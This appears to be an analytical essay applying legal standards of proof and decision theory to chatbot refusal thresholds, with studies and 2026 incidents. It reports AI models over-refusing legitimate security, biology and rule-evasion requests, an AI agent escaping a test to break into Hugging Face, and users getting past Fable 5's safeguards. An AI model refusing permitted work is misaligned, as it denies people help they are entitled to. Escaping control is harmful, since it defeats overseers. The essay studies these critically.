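Suppose that a wrongful refusal costs a freelance programmer $5 and a wrongful ban costs her $5,000 in lost work, while a malicious user would send ten requests that would each do $5,000 of harm if answered. Refusing a single request is then justified if the probability that the user is malicious is above about 0.1%. If nothing else would stop the ten requests, a ban would prevent $50,000 of harm, and the threshold for banning is about 9%. But if the classifier would catch nine of them anyway, a ban would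 prevent only $5,000 of harm, and the threshold rises to 50%. In that case, the company should refuse some requests from people who are almost certainly legitimate, but ban only people who are more likely than not to be malicious. The threshold for banning should be higher still if a ban also labels the programmer a criminal.

Bans would matter more if access to AI became essential. Someone without a bank account has trouble renting a flat or receiving a salary, and someone without an AI system might one day have similar trouble if employers and public offices assumed that everyone had one. A banned user couldn't switch to another company if companies shared their ban lists. *C* could then be thousands of dollars even for an ordinary user. Losing access would still not be a punishment in Ross's sense unless the company also blamed her, but it could be a grave loss, as some losses in the civil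 courts are.

### Can protecting the innocent leave them worse off?

In *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, Epps argues that Blackstone's principle may hurt the innocent people it is meant to protect. Now that most crimes no longer carry the death penalty, lawmakers can vary the length of sentences. If courts convict fewer people, lawmakers may lengthen sentences to make up for the lost deterrence, and wrongly convicted people would serve those longer sentences too. The public may also shun former prisoners more if it believes that courts hardly ever convict the innocent. Voters who never imagine being tried for a crime may care less about how the law treats defendants.

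A high standard of proof could even increase the number of innocent people convicted. Suppose it convicts 1% of the innocent people whom the police arrest, while a lower standard would convict 1.5%. If the police arrest 10,000 innocent people a year under the lower standard, 150 are convicted. If the high standard leads to so much more crime that the police arrest 16,000, 160 are convicted. But arrests of innocent people would have to rise by more than half for the high standard to convict more of them, which is a lot to expect from a change in the standard of proof.

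Johnson, in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, doubts that the principle has these bad effects and argues that it promotes equality. If the standard of proof were lower, prosecutors would bring more borderline cases. Rich defendants could still pay for good lawyers, but overworked public defenders would have even less time for each poor defendant. Johnson adds that many of the pressures Epps describes would exist whatever the standard. John Bronsteen and Jonathan Masur used research into happiness to argue that being convicted at all hurts people much more than a longer sentence does, so the innocent people who escape conviction probably gain more than those still convicted lose through longer sentences.

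Epps (2016), in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, concedes that his account was one-sided and didn't show that the principle harms the innocent overall. On equality, he replies that prosecutors may already avoid charging rich defendants with good lawyers, and that a lower standard of proof would expose more of them to trial. He doesn't know which effect is larger. He still holds that an intuition about one trial can't settle the design of a whole system. Even if a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, we would still need to know how police, lawmakers and voters will respond to the rule.

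If a policy refuses 111 legitimate users for each malicious one, a refusal is very weak evidence that a user is malicious. If the company admits this, an employer who sees a refusal in an employee's chat history has little reason for suspicion. A company that boasts that its classifier hardly ever makes mistakes could do more harm to the legitimate users it refuses, even if it refuses fewer of them. Leniency could also hurt legitimate users. After a serious attack, a company might block a whole subject, and they would lose more than they had gained. Nobody has measured how likely that is, and the company might block the subject even under a stricter policy.

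Epps's worry about voters applies less to chatbots. Many of the people whom a chatbot refuses are paying customers, who can complain or leave.

### Laudan's comparison of two risks

In *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, the philosopher Larry Laudan (2015) asks which danger an innocent person should fear more, a false conviction or an attack by someone the courts wrongly freed. For American cases of violent crime in 2008, he estimates that about 11,000 of the 360,000 people convicted were innocent, and that about 93,000 of the 232,000 people arrested but not convicted were guilty.

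Laudan estimated that only about 12,000 of those 93,000 had been acquitted at trial. He based this on Scottish cases, in which juries could choose between "not guilty" and "not proven", and on an old survey of American judges' opinions of their juries' verdicts. The other 81,000 had never reached trial. Surveys of prosecutors suggested that 56% of dropped cases ended for reasons unrelated to innocence, such as a shortage of staff. Laudan assumed that two-thirds of the people in those cases were guilty, matching the conviction rate at trial.

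On these figures, the system freed about eight guilty people for each innocent person it convicted, which is close to Blackstone's ratio. Laudan thinks that is far too many guilty people to free. In earlier work that Picinali cites, Laudan calculated that each false acquittal allows more than 36 further crimes, seven of them violent. Anyone who considers a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal would then have to consider it as bad as seventy violent crimes.

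The calculation has serious weaknesses. It assumes that people commit no crimes in prison, and Ross notes that prison can make them more likely to offend afterwards. Laudan concludes that the standard of proof needs "drastic re-adjustment", but most of his false acquittals are cases that prosecutors dropped for reasons other than weak evidence, such as a lack of staff, which a lower standard wouldn't fix.

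Ross also objects that if violent crime became common enough, Laudan's reasoning would allow courts to imprison people on reasonable suspicion. This is a strong objection to using the argument to guide punishment, but a much weaker one to using it to guide refusals, because a company may reasonably refuse people on far less suspicion than that.

An ordinary person might be refused by a chatbot and might also be attacked by someone it helped. She is far more likely to be refused, so whether she should want a stricter threshold depends on how much worse an attack would be. If a stricter threshold leads to two more refusals a year for her, at $5 each, she loses $10. If it also lowers her risk of being killed by one in 200,000, she should want it, because at $10 million per life the added safety is worth $50. If it lowers the risk by only one in five million, the added safety is worth $2, and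 she should prefer the lenient threshold. She can reach either conclusion without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

### Searches, licences and predictions of crime

Several other legal procedures resemble refusals more closely than a criminal trial does. British police can stop and search someone if they have reasonable grounds for suspicion, and airports search every passenger without any such grounds. An innocent person who is searched loses a few minutes and usually some dignity. But the search settles the doubt and the passenger can board her plane, whereas a refused user loses the same few minutes and still doesn't get her answer.

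Licensing is similar to a low refusal threshold because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Someone who wants to handle explosives has to show that she is fit to, and if she can't, she is refused a licence without being convicted of planning a bombing. But she can send in certificates to support her application, whereas a chatbot often can't check what its users say about themselves.

Preventive detention, like a refusal, is a response to what someone might do. In *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, Jellema (2025) considers a hypothetical law that lets courts send repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years, and asks how likely another violent crime must be before a court may do so.

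Jellema first tries a reversed Blackstone ratio. In 1977 the psychologist John Monahan suggested that it might be better to commit ten harmless people to hospital for three days than to let one person go free and kill someone in that time. Suppose freeing a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, and detaining a dangerous person is half as bad as detaining a harmless one. Detention is then justified when the probability that the person is dangerous exceeds about 10%. Jellema finds that threshold far too low for two years' detention, especially as most violent crimes aren't killings. Jellema accepts a threshold of about 50%, which follows if detaining a harmless person is instead 70% as bad as freeing a dangerous one.

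Jellema uses a method he calls reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they agree. A critic could say that he changed the numbers until they gave a comfortable answer, but the method lets anyone who dislikes the threshold see which assumption to dispute. A company could use the same method for refusals. If its estimates of *H* and *C* imply that it should refuse every chemistry student, it should check whether it has overestimated the harm or undervalued the students' work, but it shouldn't assume that the estimates are wrong. Monahan's ratio was for three days in hospital, and a much more lopsided ratio may be reasonable for a refusal that delays a user by ten minutes.

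The answer also depends on whom the company asks. Jellema describes a study of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the threshold formula, the patients' answer justifies restraining someone only if the probability that they need it is above 99%, and the doctors' answer justifies it above 12.5%. A company that asks only its safety team how bad a refusal is should expect an equally one-sided answer.

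### Refused because of who else asks

When a system refuses a woman because one in a hundred people who ask her question is malicious, it relies on statistics about other people. Courts resist doing this even when the statistics are much stronger, a puzzle known as the proof paradox. In a standard example, ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners in a yard attack a guard. The other stands aside, but nobody can tell which prisoner he is. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people think a court shouldn't convict any of them on that evidence alone. They would be more willing to convict on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time.

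One explanation is that if the prisoner were innocent, the 99% figure would be the same, whereas an eyewitness would probably have said something different. Another is that probability alone can't justify blame. Ross explains this with an idea from the philosopher Lara Buchak. If one of two children made a mess, and each is equally likely to have done it, their parent shouldn't half-blame both, but should find out more and blame a child only after coming to believe that this child did it.

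If the paradox is about blame, a refusal that blames nobody avoids it. Many airports have limited the liquids passengers can carry because a very few passengers might bring explosives. People find the rule tiresome, but they don't take it as a judgment of their character.

If the paradox is about evidence, the refused woman still has a complaint, because the system would have refused her whether or not she was malicious. There is better reason to refuse a man who says he hates his neighbour and then asks about undetectable poisons, since a legitimate user would be much less likely to begin that way. But her complaint isn't very strong, because the system refused her for a question she chose to ask and would refuse anyone else who asked it.

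She would have a stronger complaint if the system used her nationality. Suppose 10,000 people ask a question about toxins. A thousand of them live in one country, and 20 of those are malicious, compared with two of the other 9,000. With a threshold of 0.1%, a system that uses country of residence should refuse everyone in the first country and answer everyone else. It turns away 980 legitimate users and helps two malicious ones. A system that doesn't use country of residence should refuse all 10,000, because 0.22% of them are malicious, and it turns away 9,978 legitimate users.

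Using the country spares 8,998 legitimate people a refusal, and if one wrongful compliance is as bad as 1,000 wrongful refusals, it cuts the total harm by about 70%. Nobody in the first country is worse off than under the rule that refuses everyone. But all the wrongful refusals would fall on 980 people there because of what 20 of their neighbours might do. A company might accept that for one dangerous question, but it would be much harder to defend for hundreds, because the same people would be refused each time, and they can't change where they live as easily as they can stop asking about toxins.

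## Who bears the cost of each error

In the toxin example, the wrongful refusals all fell on residents of one country, while the people they protected could live anywhere. Many safeguards distribute harms and benefits unevenly in this way. A threshold that causes the least harm overall can still harm one group to protect another, and the company that sets it bears only part of the harm from either kind of error.

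### Users, patients and strangers

The refused user is usually the first person harmed by a wrongful refusal. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for easy security improvements to a product he controlled. It found one flaw, which took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. He lost some time and got angry. But if another flaw remains and somebody exploits it, the customers whose data leaks could lose far more than he did, and they will never know that a refusal played a part.

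Refusing legitimate researchers can also harm patients. Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional drug development. The company gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure medicine that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Similar research today would probably trigger the safeguards, and patients might wait longer for the medicine.

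Suppose a new drug would save 1,200 lives a year, and one wrongful refusal in a million delays such a drug by a month. Each delay leads to 100 deaths, so at $10 million per life, the average wrongful refusal costs patients $1,000, even if the researcher lost only ten minutes. If one in a billion causes such a delay, the average cost is $1. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and a company that asks only its users what refusals cost them will miss the cost to patients.

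When a model wrongly helps a malicious user, it mostly harms strangers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to run a fake dating service for Indonesian men and was likely defrauding hundreds of them a month. Another network posed as law firms and offered to recover fraud victims' money. The victims of these schemes may never have used ChatGPT, so they can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor.

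Refusals don't protect all potential victims equally. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, by Khorramrouz and Levy, found that models refused to write harmful content about some groups more readily than about others, with differences by gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion.

### What the company pays

A company loses customers when its system refuses too many legitimate users, and risks blame and lawsuits when its system helps an attacker. Acting in its own interest, it will choose the right threshold only if it bears the same share of the harm from each kind of error.

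Suppose a wrongful refusal does $5 of harm and a wrongful compliance does $5,000, so *H*/*C* is 1,000. The table shows what the company would choose if it considered only its own losses.

| Company's loss per wrongful refusal | Company's loss per wrongful compliance | Its own cost ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $500 | 1,000 | Right threshold |
| $0.50 | $50 | 100 | Too lenient |
| $0.50 | $5,000 | 10,000 | Too strict |

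In the first row the company ignores 90% of the harm on each side and still gets the threshold right.

There are several reasons to expect the second row. Victims of fraud seldom learn which chatbot wrote the messages that fooled them, but refused customers know which company to blame. Malicious users can be paying customers, so stopping them can cost the company revenue. A company also can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $200 billion and helps to cause a $1 trillion catastrophe, at least four-fifths of the loss falls on other people, however strict liability law is.

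The third row is also plausible, because an attack that investigators trace to a chatbot makes headlines and a drug that arrives a month late does not. Critics of drug regulators similarly complain that officials are blamed for approving a dangerous drug but rarely for delaying a good one.

Governments can add to the pressure to refuse. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Trump administration blocked the distribution of Fable 5 in June after hearing that somebody had got past its cybersecurity safeguards. By July David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, was complaining that American safeguards had "impaired defensive security". A company that saw the June block would probably refuse more requests, though Sacks's criticism might lead it to reconsider.

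When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, it put the burden of its safeguards on a minority of its customers. It says the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Launching early let Anthropic sell the model sooner and most customers use it sooner, but biologists had to use an older one. They were no worse off than before the launch, but they went without most of its benefits so that others could have them. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, told his followers that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune.

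Companies probably have too little reason to refuse scammers, whose victims are scattered and whose tools are hard to trace. They may have too much reason to refuse security researchers, because officials and journalists watch for AI-assisted hacking. Their incentives conflict for the worst catastrophes, because a company would face enormous blame but could pay for only a fraction of the damage. These are inferences from a handful of episodes, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the harm from each kind of error companies bear.

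### Security defenders

Wrongful refusals fall heavily on people whose work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Scale, examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from legitimate users. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. Software searched the replies for typical refusal phrases, and the researchers also counted evasive or uselessly vague answers as refusals.

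The models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

| Kind of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Contains an attack-related term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no such term | 11.2% |
| States that the user is authorised or on the defending team | 21.8% |
| Makes no such statement | 11.6% |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
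| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused requests with attack-related terms at 2.72 times the rate of other requests. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent", but they compared different requests, not two wordings of the same one. Some of the gap may arise because students used words like "exploit" when they asked for riskier things. The models also weren't simply matching words against a list, since a program given a numerical summary of each whole request predicted refusals far better than one given only the attack-related terms and statements of authorisation.

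More oddly, statements of authorisation seem to make refusal more likely. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote requests to remove these statements while keeping the task the same, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than comparing different requests, but some of the drop could be chance, because models vary between attempts and the researchers don't report resending the original wording. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for requests with both an attack-related term and a statement of authorisation, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of them.

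The models may have been right to treat stated authorisation as suspicious. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, measures the strength of evidence by how much more often harmful acts produce it than harmless ones. About 6% of the students' requests stated authorisation. If 30% of malicious users' requests do, such a statement multiplies the odds of malice by five, and a system that disregarded it would lose useful evidence. The study has no malicious users, so it can't show how often they state authorisation. Whether or not the suspicion is justified, honest defenders do worse by explaining themselves, and once they learn this they will stop, which leaves the system with less information.

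The study's software also overcounts refusals. Three of the researchers read 200 replies and judged 35% to be refusals, while the software had flagged 50% of them. It isn't clear how large the overcount is across all the replies, because the software flagged only 12% of those, so the 200 can't have been typical. The researchers also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score but give no result, so it's unknown whether refusals lowered any team's score.

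*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) compares the refusals to a cyberattack that makes a service unavailable. The comparison overstates the effect of a 12% refusal rate on a student who can rephrase a request. It is more accurate for an automated defence program that can't rephrase and may report a job as finished when the model refused half of it.

### People with bad rules, and people who test models

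Models also often refuse to help people get round an unfair rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) used 1,290 requests for such help, all written by an AI model. The rules came from governments, employers, landlords, schools and other authorities. In one request, a journalist wants to get round an authoritarian government's censorship. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person might defend the supposedly unfair rule. A control group of requests involved fair rules.

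Across 18 model versions from seven families, the models declined to help with 75% of the requests about unjust, absurd or otherwise indefensible rules. Many of those requests called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to get past a security system, but the models also declined 60% of the requests that didn't. In more than half of their refusals, they discussed what was wrong with the rule. Grok 4 helped with the most requests about bad rules, 58%, but it also helped with a third of the requests about fair ones.

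The 75% includes replies that offered sympathy or suggested a formal complaint, so some of these users would have got something useful. The models also had only the user's word that the rule was unjust, and a real tenant might describe a sensible rule as an outrage. But if a tenant lies about a ban on pets, the harm *H* is only an unauthorised pet in a flat, so the system should usually answer. The refusals fall mainly on people who have to live under rules that somebody else wrote, while a landlord who asks for help drafting the rule will probably get it.

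Fable 5's refusals also caused trouble for independent testers, who need to ask dangerous questions to find out what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93% when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones and 56% when Vals counted refusals as failures, which moved it from second place to 94th. Neither score shows how well Fable 5 would have done if it had answered every question. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, it refused about 35% of the tasks.

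The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept its secret questions for 30 days. Buyers and governments rely on outside tests to judge what a model can do, so these refusals harm them too. Anthropic can still test the model without its safeguards, but everyone else has to trust the company's own results.

### How people respond to a stricter rule

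The counts so far assume that the number of people who ask is fixed. In *Burden of Proof*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow argues that courts shouldn't reason that way, because people change what they do when the standard of proof changes. If courts require less evidence, people who do harm are more likely to face a penalty, and some of them are deterred. But people who do useful things that look similar are also more likely to face one, and some of them stop, which Kaplow calls chilling. Doctors who fear lawsuits, for example, may turn away high-risk patients. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, notes that earlier models left this effect out.

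In an example from Kaplow, a looser standard raises the expected penalty for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters only people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act, since those with less to gain were already deterred and those with more to gain will still act. If each act does 300 of harm to others, society gains about 195 for each one deterred, which is the harm minus the benefit the person forgoes. The looser standard also raises the expected penalty for a similar-looking harmless act from 10 to 12. This deters people who would have gained between 10 and 12, and society loses that benefit, about 11 for each act deterred.

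With these numbers, the looser standard is worth having if it chills fewer than about 18 harmless acts for each harmful act it deters. This calculation doesn't use the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. Kaplow points out that a legal system that deterred every harmful act but made a few mistakes would punish only innocent people, yet it might be excellent.

A refusal is a weak deterrent, because a refused attacker has lost only a minute. A ban or a report to the police is closer to Kaplow's penalty. Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a drug, as a separate case in which officials weigh the benefits and harms of allowing it. A refusal is more like these decisions, since it works mainly by withholding the answer. But how users respond to refusals still affects what the refusals achieve.

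Suppose 1,000 security defenders and ten attackers use a chatbot, and a strict new threshold leads it to refuse 200 of the defenders and eight of the attackers. The company counts 25 legitimate users refused for each malicious one. Then people react:

- Another 100 defenders hear about the refusals and stop asking. They don't appear in the company's count.
- Of the 300 defenders who now have no answer, 150 get one from another provider after some delay, and 150 go without.
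- Of the eight refused attackers, three rephrase the request and get an answer, three get one elsewhere, and two give up.

The policy has stopped two attackers, left 150 defenders without help, and delayed another 150. For each attacker stopped, 75 defenders got no help and another 75 were delayed. The company got its figure of 25 by counting all eight refused attackers as stopped.

If only two of the eight refused attackers give up, and the delay doesn't set the others back, *H* is a quarter of what it would be if all eight gave up. But *C* also falls when defenders can find help elsewhere. If both groups could switch equally easily, *H* and *C* would fall by the same proportion and the threshold would stay the same. Defenders complain that attackers can switch more easily than they can.

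### Where refused attackers go

OpenAI reports that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and the model refused. The same user had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had eventually gone ahead without the model's help. Anyone counting refusals would record this one as correct, even though it apparently didn't stop the campaign. The refusal may have made the campaign slower or clumsier, but OpenAI couldn't tell.

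OpenAI's investigators told reporters that attackers use several companies' models, so each company gets "just a glimpse" of the attackers' activity (Axios, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025).

The best-known complaint from defenders comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In July an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Its staff tried to use a leading commercial model to analyse the intruder's 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own machines, and finished the job in hours instead of the usual days.

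*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), written for Cisco's security research group, says the switch delayed the response and that most organisations couldn't have managed it. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this problem because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse them. But the intruder was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test and was looking for the answers, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported. The incident is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders in an emergency, but it provides little evidence about where malicious users go, because no malicious user was involved. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

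The security company Check Point describes criminals' use of models on their own machines as "aspirational but limited", and says that most criminals who use AI struggle with the quality of the results. Bianco replies, in effect, that freely available models have since closed most of the gap. Both could be right about different attackers, since skilled ones can switch to running their own models while unskilled ones may give up. If so, refusals would mainly stop the people who are least dangerous on their own but might gain the most from a model's help.

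A refusal that pushes an attacker to a weaker model may still reduce the damage. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) measures uplift by the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an attack. If a scammer reaches 600 people with a worse model instead of 1,000 with a better one, the refusal has protected 400 people even though the scam went ahead.

Legitimate users also leave for other models. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, says that refusals push law-abiding professionals towards Chinese models. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense says his colleagues run models on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities, partly to keep the findings secret. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so some of these people would have left even without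 refusals.

When defenders leave faster than attackers, the strict policy looks better than it is. In the example above, about 1% of the users were attackers. If half the defenders leave and all the attackers stay, that share rises to about 2%, and the company refuses roughly half as many defenders for each attacker it stops. The company might conclude that its safeguards had become more accurate, but the ratio fell only because they drove away people they were most likely to refuse by mistake.

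### What the refused might be owed

The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Kaplow quotes, thought the best system for a person is the one that minimises the undeserved harm they can expect, whether from wrongful punishment or from crime. Laudan compares the two risks in the same way. This approach works well if everyone runs similar risks, but some legitimate users are refused more often than others.

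Suppose that a set of safeguards gives everyone $50 worth of protection a year. An accountant is wrongly refused once a year, which costs him $5, so he gains $45. A security engineer is wrongly refused 300 times, at $20 each, so she loses $5,950. Under Nozick's test, he should accept the safeguards and she should reject them. If there are 1,000 accountants for each engineer, the accountants gain $45,000 between them, more than seven times her loss, so the safeguards are worth having overall even though nobody compensates her.

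There is a case for compensating the engineer when the model refuses her legitimate requests. She is paying for a service that refuses to do part of her job, and the public that benefits from the refusals also needs her work. On the other hand, she chose her profession, and its pay may already reflect the nuisance. She has no right to a private company's newest model, and she can pass some of the cost on to her clients. Pharmacists keep records of dangerous drugs at their own expense, and nobody thinks the public should reimburse them. But pharmacists know the rules in advance and can comply with them, whereas the engineer often can't tell which requests will fail.

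Paying users for each refusal would be a bad remedy, because malicious users would collect the money too, and anyone could earn it by asking alarming questions. Refunding the price of the refused request would avoid most of that problem. It would also give the company a small incentive to avoid wrongful refusals, though a few cents would hardly compensate a user who lost an afternoon.

Warning legitimate users about refusals in advance would probably help more. If a company published its refusal rates for each kind of professional task, a hospital's security team could find out before an attack that it needed another model. SANS, which trains security professionals, already advises them to test a freely available model before they need it. A large firm can follow that advice more easily than a small clinic, so the clinic has a stronger claim to help from the company.

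Companies can also let professionals verify their identity so that they are refused less often. But techtipsy's engineer objects that he would have to wait several working days, hand over an identity document and give up some data privacy, with no guarantee of approval. The people who already receive most of the wrongful refusals would then also bear the burden of avoiding them. None of these remedies would compensate a patient whose medicine arrives late. That patient could benefit only if the company refused fewer of the researchers working on the medicine.

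## Whether the ratio should differ by kind of harm

A company that wants to refuse fewer drug researchers could relax its refusal threshold for every subject, or for biology alone. It has reason to treat biology separately only if the acceptable number of wrongful refusals depends on the kind of harm. Courts demand more proof in some kinds of cases than in others, and some of their reasons also apply to refusals.

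### Three standards of proof

American courts use three main standards of proof, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Each divides the risk of a mistaken verdict differently between the two sides.

| Kind of case | Standard of proof | Who bears the risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes over money | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | Both sides about equally |
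| Some fraud claims, deportation, indefinite confinement in a mental hospital | Clear and convincing evidence | More of it falls on the side bringing the case |
| Crimes | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Almost entirely society |

The middle standard is the vaguest. When the case returned to Texas, the state court defined it in *State v. Addington* as proof that produces "a firm belief or conviction" that the allegations are true. The threshold formula can turn it into a rough number. The federal judge's 1992 suggestion that three or five might be the right ratio for confinement in a mental hospital implies a threshold of 75% or 83%.

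Texas hospitals had held Frank Addington several times before his mother asked a court to confine him indefinitely. He argued that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, because confinement wasn't a punishment and the doctors and relatives who kept watching the patient could correct a mistake. It added that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never meet the criminal standard, leaving people who badly needed treatment without it.

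Similar reasons apply to refusals. A refusal isn't a punishment, the user can often rephrase her request within a minute, and a classifier that sees only text could hardly ever prove malice beyond reasonable doubt. But the Court also thought the ordinary civil standard too low for Addington, because he stood to lose much more from a mistake than Texas did. When a question is about dangerous viruses, the public stands to lose much more than most users do, so by the same reasoning the user should bear most of the risk of error.

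Courts have disagreed even about how much proof confinement requires. *Clear but Unconvincing* (2021) notes that some have required proof beyond reasonable doubt because of the stigma of mental illness or the loss of liberty. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the US Supreme Court accepted a lower standard, preponderance of the evidence, for indefinitely confining defendants acquitted because of insanity. One of its reasons was that a court had already found beyond reasonable doubt that such a person committed a criminal act, which suggests that he is dangerous.

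That finding is evidence about the person, so it belongs in the probability. A court that raises the probability and also lowers the standard counts the finding twice. An AI company would make the same mistake if it set a stricter threshold for a subject because many attackers ask about it. A high base rate already makes each user more likely to be malicious, and only the harm of the two errors should change the threshold. (If a classifier's scores ignore the base rate, the company does need a different cut-off score in each subject, just to apply the same threshold everywhere.)

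### What a single threshold would cost

Subjects differ in how severe the harm could be, how much uplift the model gives and how valuable the legitimate uses are. These differences change *H* and *C*, the harms of the two errors, and therefore the threshold. A company that uses the same threshold for every subject can do a lot of avoidable harm.

Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot about pathogens, and 20 of them are malicious. Another 100,000 ask for help with persuasive letters, and 1,000 of them are scammers. Each wrongful refusal does one unit of harm. Helping a malicious user does 10,000 units in the first group and 20 in the second. The company that runs the chatbot can't tell which users in either group are malicious.

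| | Pathogens | Letters | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.1% | Answer everyone: 200,000 | Refuse everyone: 99,000 | 299,000 |
| A threshold for each subject (0.01% and 4.8%) | Refuse everyone: 99,980 | Answer everyone: 20,000 | 119,980 |

The single threshold gives the wrong result in both subjects. Lowering it until the system refused everybody would reduce the total to about 199,000, still two-thirds more than with separate thresholds. Although the scammers in this example are fifty times as common as the malicious users asking about pathogens, the system should still help them, because refusing would harm the other letter writers more than the scams harm their victims.

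### The case for one rule

Users can predict a single rule more easily. With thresholds of 0.01% and 4.8%, a small change of wording could move a request into a subject where the system refuses at a level of suspicion almost 500 times lower. A geneticist who wants help with a program that compares virus sequences is asking about both programming and biology, and she can't know which threshold applies. Attackers can exploit the same boundary by presenting a biology question as a programming task.

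Separate thresholds also mean that two people equally likely to be malicious may get different answers. That isn't unfair in itself if one of them could do far more damage. It becomes harder to defend when one profession faces the strict threshold every working day, as biologists do.

People can also draw these distinctions only so finely. In *Addington*, the Supreme Court admitted that jurors may not grasp the differences between the three standards and probably understood the middle one least. At the time, Mississippi and Texas allowed confinement on a preponderance of the evidence. The Court attributed this to a belief that the different standards lead to similar results.

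A classifier can apply a numerical cut-off more exactly than a jury can, but somebody still has to estimate the harm. In the earlier example with five guesses, the estimate was typically wrong by a factor of about 12. With errors that large, a company has little basis for treating subjects with estimated ratios of 100 and 200 differently, but it can reasonably separate 20 from 10,000. This favours a few broad bands, similar to the law's three standards, over a separate number for every subject.

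A more troubling objection is that companies and governments may be strict about whatever has been in the news. A subject such as nerve agents or hacking can get a strict rule because it makes headlines, even when the model adds little to what attackers can already do. A single threshold would prevent this, but it would have the drawbacks shown in the table. A company could instead publish its bands and the reasons for them, so that critics can check whether the strict ones cover the worst harms.

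### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic used very different rules for different subjects when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, advanced AI development, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic also gave the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

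Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic was no longer certain that the narrow range was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. Mythos 5, for instance, outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for that task.

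According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help. The company judged that the model fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but this was much less clear than with earlier models. A broad block is easier to justify when the possible harm is enormous and the company is unsure how much its model would help an attacker. But the company's block also caught questions about lab results and school biology, whose answers would not help an attacker.

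According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set a larger safety margin for cybersecurity than it had in any earlier launch. The margin catches more harmful requests and gives some protection against people who try to trick the classifier, since a trick that works only slightly will usually get them an answer to a harmless question inside the margin. Such tricks are a reason to be wary of requests that look almost innocent, because some may come from attackers.

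The restriction on AI development had a weaker basis. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might have poorer safeguards, but admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. It also had a commercial interest in not helping its rivals. Two days after the launch, Anthropic stopped secretly weakening answers and began openly falling back to an Opus model.

Fable 5's strictness varied by subject. It refused nearly all requests in one subject, but Anthropic's tests found that it refused very few harmless prompts about the company's general usage rules, users' wellbeing, and bias.

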